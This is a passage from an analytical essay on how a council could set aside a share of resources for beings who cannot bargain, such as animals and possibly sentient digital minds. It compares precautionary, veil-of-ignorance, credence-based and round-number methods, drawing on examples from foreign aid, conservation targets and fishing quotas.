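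Caution about sentience can also support opposite policies, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example of fishing shows. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, we should restrict fishing on weak evidence that they feel pain, but if we most want to avoid harming the people who catch and eat fish, or interfering with their freedom, we should wait for strong evidence. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of Birch's book, describes the two dangers as a quiet catastrophe if we ignore these questions and a needless loss of freedom if we answer yes too hastily.

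Reserving resources for AI risks giving them to systems that experience nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine humans living modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered in server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy minds. If the minds do not exist, the humans have given up most of what they had for machines that could not benefit.

The margin might instead come out of the share of other beings who can't bargain. Suppose the council has fixed the total reserve and is dividing it between digital minds and hens. A unit of resources produces 40 units of welfare for the digital minds if they are sentient, 4 for the hens and 1 for the bargaining parties. If the margin came out of the council's own share, withholding a unit from sentient digital minds would lose 39 units of welfare and giving one to non-sentient digital minds would lose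 1, a ratio of 39:1. If it comes out of the hens' share, the losses are 36 and 4, a ratio of only 9:1. The case for a margin is therefore much weaker when it comes out of the share of animals that are more likely to feel something.

Birch argues that treating sentient beings as if they felt nothing tends to do them terrible harm, while the harm from treating a non-sentient being as sentient is often less serious and easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that the comparison depends on how frequent and how severe each kind of error is, which nobody knows. They imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy a colony of ten million ants unless someone diverts it towards a neighbour. Even if we were sure that ants were sentient, it would not be obvious that saving them was the cautious choice.

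Sunstein's objection is convincing against the view that caution alone settles the matter. It is weaker against the cost-ratio rule, which already counts the harm of reserving too much. If the council decided that reserving too much was three times as bad as reserving too little, it would reserve about 5 units under the same lognormal curve, half its best estimate. The objection does show that the council has to argue for its ratio, because an appeal to caution isn't enough to justify a margin.

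### Can the council take back what it didn't need to give?

A better argument for a large margin is that reserving too much may be easier to correct than reserving too little. The council can release a surplus once it knows more, but if it has reserved too little, the bargaining parties may have spent the rest by then, or the animals may have died. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about wilderness in 1974. A government that leaves a valley alone can still develop it later, but one that develops it may never be able to restore it. Waiting therefore has a value of its own if the government might learn something in the meantime.

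Being able to release reserved resources later can change the reserved share a great deal. Suppose the council could hold a unit for ten years and then release it, with the bargaining parties losing only a tenth of its value to them. The loss from a wasted unit would then be 0.1 instead of 1. If the loss from a missing unit were still 3, the ratio would rise from 3:1 to 30:1, and the reserve from 21 units to 76. The council would initially reserve most of the resources, even though it expected to release most of them later.

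The argument works only if a shortfall is harder to correct than a surplus. If the council could top up a small reserve as easily as it could release a large one, and the beings lost only a tenth of the benefit by waiting, the loss from a missing unit would also fall by nine-tenths, and the ratio would return to 3:1. A government that funds animal welfare from an annual budget may be close to this position, because it can spend more next year, although it can't undo the suffering of the animals that lived this year. Galaxies and land are different, because owners who have settled in are likely to resist giving any back.

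The council can recover a surplus only if the money hasn't been spent. Many farmed chickens live for a few weeks, so the council can help those now alive only by spending the money at once, and it can't get that money back if it later decides that chickens feel nothing. If it held the reserve until the evidence improved, it could still change its mind, but the chickens alive now would get no help.

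Waiting also does harm if people urgently need the resources the council is holding. Somebody who dies of a treatable disease while the money sits in a trust gets nothing from its release ten years later. In that case, the loss from a wasted unit is far more than a tenth of its value. Delay also reduces what some other resources can provide, since computer chips become obsolete and the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach.

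Spending on digital minds can be harder still to reverse. If the council uses the reserve to create a million of them, it can release the surplus only by switching them off or giving them less to live on, and it would first have to be very sure that they felt nothing. If it concluded that they did feel something but that it had created too many, it would owe them the support it had meant to take back. Computing power is easier to release if it has been reserved but not yet used to run minds.

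The evidence might also never arrive. Birch thinks that conclusive evidence about the hardest cases is unlikely any time soon, so he proposes that panels revisit their decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears. If nobody ever has grounds to reduce a temporary reserve of 76 units, it is in effect permanent, and the council should have counted the full cost of a wasted unit from the start. That would have led it back to a reserve of 21 units.

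Finally, somebody has to decide when the beings no longer need the surplus. The bargaining parties would have the same motive to find a surplus as they had to reserve little, so a large reserve may not protect anyone for long. Independent trustees may be reluctant to give up the resources that make them important. The council could reduce both problems by specifying in advance what evidence would justify a release, though it would have to do so before knowing what such evidence might look like.

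## Where do round-number shares come from, and do they last?

A council could skip the calculations and reserve a familiar fraction, such as a tenth. People who have to agree on a number often choose a round one, even when they have a calculation. Toxicology's factor of 100 is one example, and the 10% for altruists in *AI 2040* is probably another.

### Why negotiators stop at conspicuous numbers

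The economist Thomas Schelling explained the habit in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a few dozen people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with nothing arranged beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked people to divide $100 into two piles, with a prize if an unseen partner divided it the same way. Any division would have won if both had picked it, but 36 out of 41 chose $50 and $50. Such answers are focal points, options that people choose because each expects the others to choose them.

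Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people want different things. Two negotiators usually have a range of possible deals that both prefer to no deal. Within that range, each will give way if she is sure that the other won't, so they need something that leads them to expect the same deal. A conspicuous number can do this because both can see it. In Schelling's example, a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 invites the buyer to knock off the last $7.63.

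This also explains why such numbers are hard to change by small amounts. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but if she retreats to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep going, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%. So she has a reason to defend 50% even if she doesn't think it is especially fair.

The defence is weaker for a reserved share, because it relies on each retreat hurting someone in the bargaining, and those who lose when the share shrinks are absent. Zero is also a conspicuous number, and it leaves the members with the most resources.

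### How churches, economists and a commission arrived at 0.7%

Since 1970 the United Nations has urged rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on foreign aid. *Ghost of 0.7%* (Clemens and Moss, 2005) traces the figure to the World Council of Churches, which suggested in 1958 that rich countries devote at least 1% of their income to grants and loans for poorer ones. Public and private flows of capital to poor countries were about 0.5% of rich countries' income in 1955. Clemens and Moss think the churches chose 1% because it was a round number that would roughly double that share.

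*That One Per Cent Aid Target* (2006) instead credits President Kennedy's economic advisers in early 1961, though it acknowledges that the idea had earlier roots. The churches seem to have the better claim, since in December 1960, before Kennedy took office, the UN General Assembly had already expressed the hope of reaching about 1%.

At around the same time, economists calculated how much foreign capital poor countries needed. Suppose a country produces $100 million a year, needs $4 of capital for each $1 of annual output, and wants to grow by 5%. It has to add 5% to its $400 million of capital, which means investing $20 million. If its people save only $15 million, the other $5 million has to come from abroad. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Hollis Chenery made more elaborate versions of this calculation for the developing world. Their estimates for the 1960s ranged from under $6 billion a year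 to $17 billion. Rich countries' incomes came to about $1 trillion, so 1% of them, about $10 billion, fell within that range.

That 1% included private investment. In 1968 officials at the UN's trade and development conference suggested that governments should provide 0.75%, assuming that official money would remain two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. The following year the Pearson Commission, a group of prominent politicians and economists under the former Canadian prime minister Lester Pearson, recommended 0.70%. Its purpose was largely to win over legislatures, especially the US Congress.

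Sartaj Aziz, who worked for the commission, later told Clemens and Moss how its staff had chosen the figure. They thought 0.6% would be too modest, because countries like France had already reached 0.72%. They preferred 0.70% to 0.75% as a "simple, attainable and adequate" target. At 2025 incomes, the extra 0.05 percentage points would be worth more than $30 billion a year if every donor paid in full.

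Poor countries gave up nothing for the commission's figure and got no firm promise. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that each rich country would "exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7% by the middle of the decade, without defining "best efforts". Clemens and Moss found no UN forum in which any government had agreed to reach the target.

### The same sum forty years later

Clemens and Moss repeated the calculation with newer figures. They assumed that $3.50 of capital produces $1 of output and that poor countries should grow by 6% a year, so these countries need to invest 3.5 × 6% = 21% of their income. The share of rich countries' income that has to come from abroad is then

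poor countries' income × (21% − their savings rate) ÷ rich countries' income

In 1963 the poorest countries saved 13.1% of their combined income of $98.5 billion, which left a savings gap of about $7.8 billion, or 0.64% of rich countries' income. By 2003 they saved 20.3% of $1.1 trillion. The gap in dollars had hardly changed, but it was only 0.03% of rich countries' income, which had grown 23-fold before allowing for inflation. Official aid had also shrunk to about a third of the capital reaching the poorest countries, so the same calculation would give an aid target of 0.01%. For developing countries as a whole, the calculated target was negative.

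Clemens and Moss don't recommend giving 0.01%, because they think aid leads to investment, and investment to growth, much less reliably than the model assumes. The economist William Easterly calculated that if the model had been right, income per person in Zambia would have reached $20,000. It was actually about $600.

The original result also depended heavily on the assumed ratio of capital to output. By Clemens and Moss's figures, the need for all developing countries in 1963 was 0.07% of rich countries' income if $3 of capital produces $1 of output, and 2.06% if it takes $4. Economists at the time used both ratios. The method could therefore have supported a wide range of targets, and the one it did support was already popular.

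Clemens and Moss also object to setting aid as a fraction of the donors' income, since the size of the French economy has no bearing on what Ghana needs. This objection is good if the aim is to meet a particular need, but weaker if the aim is to divide something fairly, because then the total matters.

### Who gives 0.7% now?

By 2005, five countries gave more than 0.7%: Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Six others, including Britain and France, had promised to reach it by 2015. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), only four of the 34 donors in its aid committee exceeded the target in 2025: Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%). The average was 0.26%, less than half of the 0.54% that Aziz remembered for 1961, although donors have changed how they count loans since then.

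Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall, while Germany cut by 17.4% and France and Britain by about 11% each. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026. On a slightly different measure, that would take aid from 0.25% of income to 0.23%, and the OECD projects 0.21% by 2028.

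Britain did reach 0.7%, and wrote it into law in 2015. It then cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, rather than to something like 0.68%, and later announced a cut to 0.3% by 2027. Schelling's reasoning would lead us to expect this, since a government that gives up one conspicuous number will look for another to stop at. A number that prevents many small cuts may therefore do little to prevent an occasional large one.

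### Targets for land, and what species need

Conservation provides a better test of whether politically chosen numbers are too low, because biologists have made separate estimates of how much land wildlife needs. *Policy-driven versus evidence-based conservation* (Svancara, Brannon and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 159 articles containing 222 targets and compared the targets based on policy with those based on research.

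*How Much Is Enough?* (Tear, Kareiva and colleagues, 2005) compares policy targets for conservation with figures from research. The policy targets averaged 13.1% and included the 12% of each country that the UN's Brundtland Commission suggested protecting in 1987. Figures from conservation assessments averaged 30.6%, or 2.3 times the policy average. In these assessments, planners work out how much of a region they would have to protect to achieve a stated aim, such as keeping a viable population of every species. Figures from threshold analyses, in which researchers look for the point at which further loss of habitat causes a sharp decline, averaged 41.6%, or 3.2 times the policy average.

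Wilhere (2006), in *A Critique of Svancara and Colleagues*, complained that the averages counted some estimates twice, because review articles repeated figures from other studies. Svancara and colleagues replied that leaving out the reviews would change the two research averages only slightly, to 30.2% and 42.3%. Wilhere's more important criticism was that many of the supposedly evidence-based targets started from scientists' own views about acceptable risk. One group, for example, had used targets they "felt comfortable with". Svancara and colleagues accepted that targets always involve judgement, but saw a big difference between judgement based on political whim and judgement informed by data and peer review.

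Both points seem right. The data can show how much land gives a species a 95% chance of surviving for a century, but not whether 95% is high enough. Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about risk, and a government willing to lose more species could protect less land without being inconsistent.

The political number has since moved towards the biologists'. *How percentage‐protected targets can support positive biodiversity outcomes* (Carroll and Noss, 2022) describes how it rose from 12% to 17% in 2010 and then to a proposed 30% by 2030. Governments adopted the 30% target in December 2022. Carroll and Noss think even 30% is probably inadequate in the long run, though it may be the most that is feasible this decade. So a round number can also rise in large steps if enough people campaign for the next one.

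### A fifth of New Zealand's new fishing quota

In the 1980s, Māori had much less power than the New Zealand government, but they had legal claims it could not easily ignore. In 1986 the government began dividing the permitted catch of each fish species into tradable quota, which it gave to existing commercial fishers. Māori objected that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had guaranteed them their fisheries. According to the Environment Guide's *Māori Role in Commercial Fishing*, the government responded by buying back 10% of the quota for them. The New Zealand Government's *Fisheries Deed of Settlement* (1992) records that a 1989 law required this 10% to be transferred in instalments by October 1992.

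The second number came from further talks, which the government and Māori agreed to hold in February 1990. In the 1992 settlement, the government promised Māori 20% of the quota for every new species it brought into the system. It also provided $150 million, part of which helped Māori buy half of Sealord, one of the country's largest fishing companies. In return, as Decision Maker explains, Māori agreed that all their current and future claims to commercial fishing rights were settled. The timing depended partly on Sealord being for sale. The New Zealand High Court (2025) quotes an earlier judgment that called the chance to buy into the company "a tide which had to be taken at the flood".

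The second share may have been larger than the first partly because it was cheaper to give. To provide the 10%, the government had to buy quota back from people who already held it, but nobody yet held quota for species outside the system. If so, it would be easier to reserve a large share of newly available land or computing power than of land that people already own.

Māori used their assets to add to the original 20%, and the Environment Guide puts their present stake at close to 30% of commercial fishing. But the settlement was not completely secure. RNZ's *Crown breached one of oldest Treaty Settlements by appropriating Māori fishing quota* (2025) reports a High Court ruling that the government had taken some of the settlement quota without compensation. Māori could challenge this because they had an organisation, Te Ohu Kaimoana, to protect the settlement in court. Animals with a reserved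 share would need people with the legal standing to sue on their behalf.

### The Cali Fund's first thousand dollars

Companies developing medicines, crops and cosmetics can use free databases of genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, and have had no duty to share their earnings with the countries where the organisms live. In 2024, governments at a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, agreed to set up a fund to change this, and it opened in February 2025.

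The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) explains that the governments chose an "indicative rate" of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. The rate applies to companies in relevant sectors that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The two options yield the same amount only when profit is 10% of revenue. If a company with a 30% profit margin can choose between them, it would pay a third as much under the revenue option.

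Companies are meant to pay for using the data, but payment is voluntary and they get the same access if they pay nothing. Makowska Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, estimates from data on 21,690 eligible companies that the fund could raise about $0.9 billion a year with realistic voluntary participation, or $3.6 billion if everyone paid.

The Cali Fund's first payment was $1,000, from the British start-up TierraViva AI in November 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund, one year on* found no other payments a year after the launch. Governments are due to ratify the rates or reopen negotiations over them at their next conference, in Armenia in October 2026.

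British officials had tried to get a few large companies to contribute first. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* quotes a December 2024 email in which an official told AstraZeneca that the government was contacting likely "frontrunners" so that others would follow. *Industry groups say Cali Fund for biodiversity 'not the right approach'* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) describes how little support the fund had from industry. A company that looked to its competitors for the norm would have found that they paid nothing, so zero was a stronger focal point than 1%.

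### Are round numbers worth having?

Outsiders can easily remember and check a round number. A journalist needs only one table to find out whether Denmark gives 0.7%. To check a credence-weighted share, she would need to know what the council believed and whether it was being honest. Clemens and Moss counted 45 mentions of the aid target in leading English-language newspapers in 1980–84 and 584 in 2000–04, though fuller archives may explain some of the increase. Carroll and Noss think percentage targets for land seem to work partly because they are simple to communicate and monitor. The protected share of land has roughly tripled within a few decades, to about 16%.

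A round number is also easier to defend against gradual cuts. In one of the veil-of-ignorance calculations, the council reserved 17 units. Any study that slightly lowered the odds of sentience would give its members a respectable reason to propose 16, and the next study might justify 15. If the share were 20, somebody would have to explain publicly why it should become 19. But it would also be hard to move from 20 to 21 when the evidence supported giving the beings more.

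The main argument against round numbers is that they reflect what powerful parties were willing to give at the time. Pearson's staff looked at what France already spent. Tear and colleagues found that over a quarter of American recovery plans for endangered species set targets at or below the existing population, and they suspect that planners chose such low targets because politicians would accept them.

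The evidence that round numbers become ceilings is mixed. Butchart (2015) reports that when the global target for protected land was 17%, countries' own targets ranged from 3% to 50%, with 43 countries below 17% and 36 above it. Norway and Luxembourg give well over 0.7% of their income in aid. In these cases, falling short of the number seems a more common problem than stopping at it. But it is hard to know whether Denmark, at 0.72%, would give more if the target were 1%.

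A percentage also leaves people free to choose what they count. Carroll and Noss report the worry that governments will focus on how much area they protect and pay too little attention to where it is. In 2025, donors counted $23 billion spent on refugees within their own borders as aid, about 13% of the total. A council that reserves 10% of its land for animals could likewise choose land that nobody wanted.

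### Ten units or thirty for the council

Suppose the council considers two round numbers, a tenth of its resources and the 30% that governments have adopted for land. The table uses the council's original figures, in which every unit does as much good as the last. The final row uses the lognormal curve around 10 units from the discussion of precaution.

| | 10 units reserved | 30 units reserved |
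|---|---|---|
| Welfare if only the bargaining parties count (View A) | 90 | 70 |
| Welfare if everyone counts (View B) | 130 | 190 |
| Average at 20% credence in View B | 98 | 94 |
| Credence in View B that would give this credence-weighted share | 10% | 30% |
| Cost ratio that would justify it as a precaution | 1:1 | about 5:1 |

The two options differ by only 4 units of welfare on average. But if View B is right, the beings who cannot bargain would get 40 units from the smaller share and 120 from the larger.

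The council can't use Schelling's theory to choose between 10 and 30 percent, because both numbers are round. Members who want to give little can cite the tithe that many churches ask for, and members who want to give more can cite the 30 percent target for land. The stronger side will probably get its number, and both sides will then have some reason to keep it.

The council could limit this by calculating a figure first and then rounding it, but it would still have to decide which way to round. Pearson's staff had a suggested figure of 0.75% and rounded down. From 17 units, the council could round down to 15 or up to 20, and only the members who would keep the difference get a vote.

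## How arbitrary is each method, and does it matter?

Rounding 17 units up or down changes the share much less than switching methods can. For the same council and the same 100 units, the methods give shares ranging from 0 to 100.

| Method | Units reserved | What changes the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by credence | 10, 20 or 33 | Whether each view gets its own budget, and whose returns diminish |
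| Weighing numbers and stakes | 0, or 100 once credence in View B passes 25% | The shape of the returns curve |
| Veil of ignorance | 20 to 100 | The chooser's risk aversion |
| Precautionary margin | 21 to 61 | The cost ratio |
| Round number | 10 or 30 | Which precedent the council follows |

The rows rest on different assumptions, so the table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The veil's range assumes that the beings who cannot bargain certainly have experiences. If the chooser has only 20% credence in that, every level of caution from 0.5 upwards gives between 14 and 20 units. The precautionary range covers cost ratios from 3:1 to 19:1 and starts from a best estimate of 10 units, which the council got by averaging its two moral views' recommendations. The credence and precaution rows are therefore not independent evidence.

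### The four tests, method by method

The tests are whether a small change in an input greatly changes the share, whether the share depends on how someone counts theories or beings, whether the method needs a constant that nobody can justify, and whether the people choosing have a motive to make the share small.

Dividing by credence does well on the first two. It has no visible constant either, though its starting shares rest mainly on an intuition about charitable giving. Self-interest is the serious problem, because members gain by understating their credence in View B and nobody can check what they believe.

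With linear returns, weighing the stakes fails the sensitivity test badly because the result jumps at 25% credence. Diminishing returns remove the jump, but the method still depends heavily on headcounts, and Shiller's two forecasts of digital minds in 2045 differ by a factor of about 285. The method also needs an exchange rate between moral theories. The members' motive reverses as the credence rises. At 20% credence they do best by insisting on linear returns, which give 0 units instead of the 39 given by square-root returns. At 30% they do best by insisting on steeply diminishing returns, which give 55 units instead of 100. It would at least be easy to detect anyone who changed their view of the returns curve as the credence rose.

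The share chosen behind the veil of ignorance changes smoothly with risk aversion, but admitting hens behind the veil or copying digital minds can raise it greatly. Members who know that a unit of resources does four times as much for the other beings can keep more for themselves by claiming to be very risk-averse, because extreme risk aversion leads to the worst-off rule, which reserves only 20 units for those beings.

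With a precautionary margin, the reserve changes gradually. For example, raising the cost ratio from 3:1 to 4:1 increases it from 21 units to 25. The method requires no counting beyond the best estimate, but any miscount in that estimate carries over. Its weakness is that it needs two constants, the cost ratio and the width of the curve, and members gain by keeping both low.

With a round number, the size of the reserve depends entirely on which number the council picks, and every member who wants to keep more has the same reason to prefer 10% to 30%.

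### Uncertain or arbitrary?

Some of these ranges are wide because the council lacks information. It is hard to find out whether a shrimp can suffer, but there is presumably a right answer, and a council that knew it could discard some of its figures. In such cases the council's answer is uncertain. An answer is arbitrary if the council could know every relevant fact and still have no reason to choose one figure over another. The choice of how risk-averse to be looks arbitrary in this sense. Even if the council knew exactly what life in a cage is like for a hen, it would still not know whether γ should be 1 or 2.

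The difference affects how people should settle a dispute. *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster, suggests that disagreements about facts usually call for a procedure that aims at the truth, conflicting preferences usually call for a fair compromise, and moral disagreements might call for either. Whether shrimp feel pain is a question for research, but choosing between 10% and 30% probably calls for compromise, unless someone has calculated a figure to round.

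The cost ratio, the level of risk aversion and the credence in View B are harder to classify. Someone who thinks moral questions have right answers will regard 20% as an estimate that could be too high or too low. Someone who thinks moral views only express attitudes will say there is no fact to estimate, and on that view much more of the table is arbitrary. The council can act without resolving this, because both people can agree on which questions a better science of animal minds would answer.

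The facts also determine how much an arbitrary constant matters. Behind the veil, if a unit of resources did exactly as much for the other beings as for the council, every level of caution above zero would reserve 50 units, so the choice of γ would not matter. If a unit did one and a half times as much for them, levels of caution from 0.5 up to the worst-off rule would reserve from 60 units down to 40. If it did forty times as much, the same levels would reserve from 98 units down to 2.

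The cost ratio behaves similarly. If research narrowed the council's curve for the right share from a factor of three per standard deviation to one and a half, ratios from 3:1 to 19:1 would give 13 to 19 units instead of 21 to 61. The council would be no closer to knowing how much worse neglect is than waste, but the choice of ratio within that range would change the share by at most 6 units instead of 40. This seems a good reason to fund research, even for people who think the main disagreements are moral.

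### Can the council combine the methods?

A council that trusts no single method might average one figure from each. Suppose the figures are 20 units from dividing by credence, 0 from weighing stakes with linear returns, 50 from the veil of ignorance at γ = 1, 21 from a cost ratio of 3:1, and 10 from convention. The average is about 20 and the median is exactly 20, which looks reassuring.

Combining the methods hardly narrows the range, and most of the reassurance it gives comes from the choice of figures. Using the lowest figure from each row of the table gives an average of 12 and a median of 10. Using the highest gives an average of 65 and a median of 61.

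The result also depends on which methods we list, just as some methods depend on which theories we list. Two other respectable methods, following the most credible theory and taking the highest median, reserve nothing at 20% credence in View B. Adding them to the original five lowers the average to 14 and the median to 10. If we instead replace the veil's single figure of 50 with separate figures for Harsanyi's and Rawls's versions, the median stays at 20 but the average rises to about 29.

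It would be more principled to give each method a credence, as the council already does with moral views. If it followed only the method it had most credence in, it could take a large risk for a small gain. Lloyd describes a decision-maker with 51% credence in a theory that scores three options at 10, 9 and −10, and 49% in a theory that scores them at −10, 9 and 10. Following the favoured theory means choosing the first option, which scores one point more than the second if that theory is right and 19 points less if the other is.

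To avoid this, the council would have to weigh how bad each share is according to each method, and the methods have no common unit. Someone reasoning from behind the veil might see a shortfall of 10 units as an injustice, while someone following a convention might see it only as a departure from custom. The council could instead give each method a portion of the decision in line with its credence in that method, or use a bargaining procedure between the methods. It had the same options for moral theories, and it would have to choose between them again.

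### A regress, and some ways to stop it

MacAskill and colleagues describe this problem in levels. At level 1, someone is uncertain about morality. At level 2, they are uncertain how to deal with that uncertainty, at level 3 they are uncertain how to deal with the uncertainty at level 2, and so on. If the doubt continues at every level, the council never gets a number.

They doubt that it continues. You could be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level, and people can barely understand what level 4 means. They suggest, roughly, that you climb until you reach a level where you have no doubts, and follow the theory you find there. But you may have no doubts at that level only because you haven't considered the question.

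They add that every theory must impose some rule on people who may not believe it. Even "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who think that approach is wrong. So the council can't avoid this problem by refusing to adopt a rule for combining methods, because refusing is also a policy.

This is a sensible answer for one person making a decision. It works less well for a council, which can't safely stop at a question nobody has considered if a member would gain from raising it. A member who liked the existing division could ask why the council averages its methods instead of taking their median, then bring another question to the next meeting.

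Designers of AI systems face a version of the same problem. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that the existing strategies for deciding where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement.

One proposed solution is to keep moving to higher levels of uncertainty, because the disagreement may shrink at each one. Suppose two methods recommend 10 and 50 units, and the council is torn between two rules for combining them. One rule takes the midpoint. The other is more cautious on behalf of the absent and goes three-quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher. The rules give 30 and 40. The council doesn't know which rule to use on this new disagreement either, so it applies both again and gets 35 and 37.5. Another round gives 36.25 and about 36.9. The figures converge on 36⅔, so the council gets a definite answer without deciding which rule is right.

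A proof shows that something like this happens quite generally when the rules score how good each option is. It assumes that the decision-maker has credence in only a finite number of rules, and that they all score every option on one scale. Small changes in the scores must not make a rule's answer jump, and the same rules must apply at every level. Most importantly, each rule must compromise when given two different figures, with an answer strictly between them.

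Many familiar rules do not produce a compromise. Suppose the council has 99% credence in averaging and 1% in always taking the lowest figure. Starting from 10 and 50 units, averaging gives 30 and the other rule gives 10. At the next level, the credence-weighted average of those two answers is 29.8, while the lowest is still 10. After about a hundred more rounds the average has fallen to about 17, and it keeps falling towards 10, so the rule with only 1% credence determines the final result. If the council also has some credence in always taking the highest figure, the range of answers never narrows.

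Judging every option by its worst case is uncompromising in this way, and so is following the most credible theory. A council that has read Rawls can hardly avoid giving such rules some credence. The proof shows that permanent doubt need not prevent a decision, but a real council could not rely on it as a procedure, because a member who wanted a small share would only have to persuade the others that "when in doubt, reserve the lowest figure" might conceivably be right.

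### The case for picking any defensible number

Perhaps the council is worrying too much. People don't suddenly become fit to sign contracts when they turn 18. A country could defend any age of majority from about 16 to 21, but it needs one that everybody knows, and 18 is good enough. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary in the same way, but drivers are safer with an arbitrary limit than with none, and few people feel wronged by the exact number.

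On this view, a council that has narrowed the reasonable shares to a range should pick one and concentrate on spending it well. Comparing expected welfare gives this view some support. With linear returns and 20% credence in View B, reserving 10 units gives an expected welfare of 98, and reserving 61 gives 88. By that measure, the worst choice in the range is only about a tenth worse than the best.

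As with the two round numbers, though, the average doesn't show how much is at stake if View B is right. In that case, total welfare would be 130 with 10 units reserved and 283 with 61. The top of this range is also about six times the bottom, compared with about 1.3 times for an age of majority between 16 and 21.

The comparison with the age of majority also fails because nearly everyone whom that line disadvantages soon crosses it, whereas a hen can never join the council. A speed limit that is too high leads to crashes, and the victims' families can demand a lower one, but the council may never find out that the share for shrimp is too small.

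Someone who really believes that any number in the range will do should be willing to let a lottery choose it, or to accept 61. A member who says that the figure is arbitrary and should therefore be 10 has some other reason for wanting 10.

The council may still be right to stop deliberating and choose. The argument for choosing now seems sound for a small budget that the council can change next year, since another decade of debate would probably harm the animals more than a slightly mistaken share would. The argument gets weaker as the division becomes larger and harder to reverse.

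### Is a percentage point of the universe a large loss?

If there are 20 billion galaxies to divide, reserving 10% when the right figure was 11% leaves the reserve 200 million galaxies short. For someone who thinks twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, that would be among the largest losses in history, and the comparison with speed limits would not reassure them.

The size of the loss is a strong reason to choose the share carefully. If another study had a one in a thousand chance of correcting the share by one percentage point, then on linear values it would be worth giving up 0.001% of everything, or 200,000 galaxies, to carry it out. It is hard to imagine a study that would need that much.

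The scale of the stakes is not an argument for a larger share, though. If the bargaining parties' values don't saturate either, mistakenly giving a galaxy to those who cannot bargain is also an immense loss, so the council can't decide which mistake to prefer by scale alone. And if nothing makes 11% more correct than 10%, the size of the loss doesn't change that. Whoever ends up with the smaller figure has lost a great deal but has not necessarily been wronged.

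Scale does indicate which side to favour when one side's values saturate and the other's do not. Suppose humans have nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies and value resources logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, and that all the galaxies together represent about 34 tenfold increases over present consumption. Giving up one percentage point reduces the value they get by about 0.014%. If the recipients have the other tenth and value resources linearly, the same point increases the value they get by a tenth. A council in that position should resolve its doubts in the recipients' favour. If the recipients are instead a fixed number of hens with modest needs, and one of the bargaining parties wants as many galaxies as it can get, the council should resolve its doubts in that party's favour once the hens have enough.

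An arbitrary number is also less stable when the stakes are very large, because both sides have reason to work hard to change it and neither can be shown to be mistaken. People rarely fight over whether a speed limit should be 30 or 31, but they might well fight over a percentage point that amounts to 200 million galaxies, and the fight could destroy more than the percentage point was worth. That is a reason to agree on a procedure in advance, even if nobody can fully justify the number it produces.

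### Who chooses the method?

If the bargaining parties choose the method, they will probably favour one that takes little from them. Climate negotiations show how this might look. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) compared four rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. One gives every person an equal right to emit, and another has every country cut by the same percentage. The third relates each country's costs to its emissions, and the fourth relates them to its income.

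A country with 5% of the world's people and 20% of its emissions would get 5% of the permits if they were divided equally per person, and 20% if every country had to cut emissions by the same percentage. Both rules are arguably fair, and the country can see at once that it would prefer the second.

Lange and colleagues used an energy model to project what each rule would cost the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the G77 group of developing countries with China. They then surveyed people around the world who worked on climate policy about which rules these parties supported. Respondents generally said that each party supported the rules that would cost it less. This is evidence of how the parties appear to others, not of their private motives. Respondents were also more likely to explain a region's position with reasons that reflected well on it if it was their own region or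 if it backed the rule they preferred.

Some of this may be unconscious. Lange and colleagues describe dividing $30 between two people, one of whom already has $10. Splitting the $30 equally seems fair, but so does giving $10 to the person who already has money and $20 to the other, because both then end up with $20. Each person could sincerely find the split that gives them more to be the more natural one, so a rule against arguing in bad faith would not help.

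Countries in climate talks at least have opposing interests, whereas the council's members all gain from a smaller reserve. With the council's figures, they would all gain most by weighing the stakes with linear returns and reserving nothing. If credence in View B then rose above 25%, they would probably all switch to dividing resources in proportion to credence, to keep more for themselves.

### Choosing before the result is known

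The council could commit itself to a method before anyone has worked out what the method implies. For some choices, this completely removes the motive to pick whichever option lets the members keep the most. Suppose the members have to set a level of risk aversion, γ, behind the veil, and they think a unit is equally likely to do four times as much for the other beings as for themselves or a quarter as much. The share reserved will be 80 or 20 units at γ = 0.5, and 33 or 67 at γ = 2. The average is 50 in both cases, and at every other level of risk aversion in the earlier table, so a member who only wants to keep as much as possible on average has no reason to prefer one level to another.

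The remedy doesn't help with the cost ratio, because a higher ratio means a larger reserve whatever the facts turn out to be. It doesn't help with round numbers either, since 10 is less than 30 on any evidence. It only partly helps with the choice between methods, because members can guess without exact figures that dividing by credence will take less from them than a veil of ignorance that includes every insect.

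Committing early also has a drawback, because people often discover that a method is bad by seeing its results. Lloyd reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing the fallback for their bargaining theory by whether it makes the whole theory satisfactory. Lloyd resists this approach, but it is reasonable for philosophers when they have nothing to lose. A council member, however, could call a method unsatisfactory simply because it was expensive. The members could get most of the benefit of seeing results by testing methods on other people's divisions, real or invented, and making their choice binding before they put in their own figures.

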